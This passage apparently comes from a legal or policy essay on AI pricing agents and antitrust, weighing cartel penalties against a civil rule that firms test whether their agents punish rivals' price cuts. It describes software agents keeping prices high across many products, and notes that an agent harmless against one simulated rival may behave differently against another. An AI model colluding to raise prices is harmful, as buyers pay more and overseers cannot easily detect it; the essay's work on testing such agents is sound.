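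Another objection is that penalising only the firm that uses software is unfair, because two human managers can lawfully keep prices high by watching each other. The penalised firm might also return to human pricing, with no benefit to buyers. The objection is weaker if agents can keep prices high faster, across thousands of products and in markets where people would have failed.

On balance, the case for full cartel penalties is weak, particularly since people can go to prison under the Sherman Act. A narrower civil rule is easier to defend. In markets with few sellers, it could require firms to test whether their agents punish rivals' price cuts and to change the ones that do. Firms would be liable for refusing to run the test or ignoring its result, rather than for a market price they only partly control. The test would have to use a range of simulated rivals, because an agent that looks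 harmless against one may behave differently against another.

Requiring the manager to approve each price would achieve much less, because no single step would have looked wrong to her.
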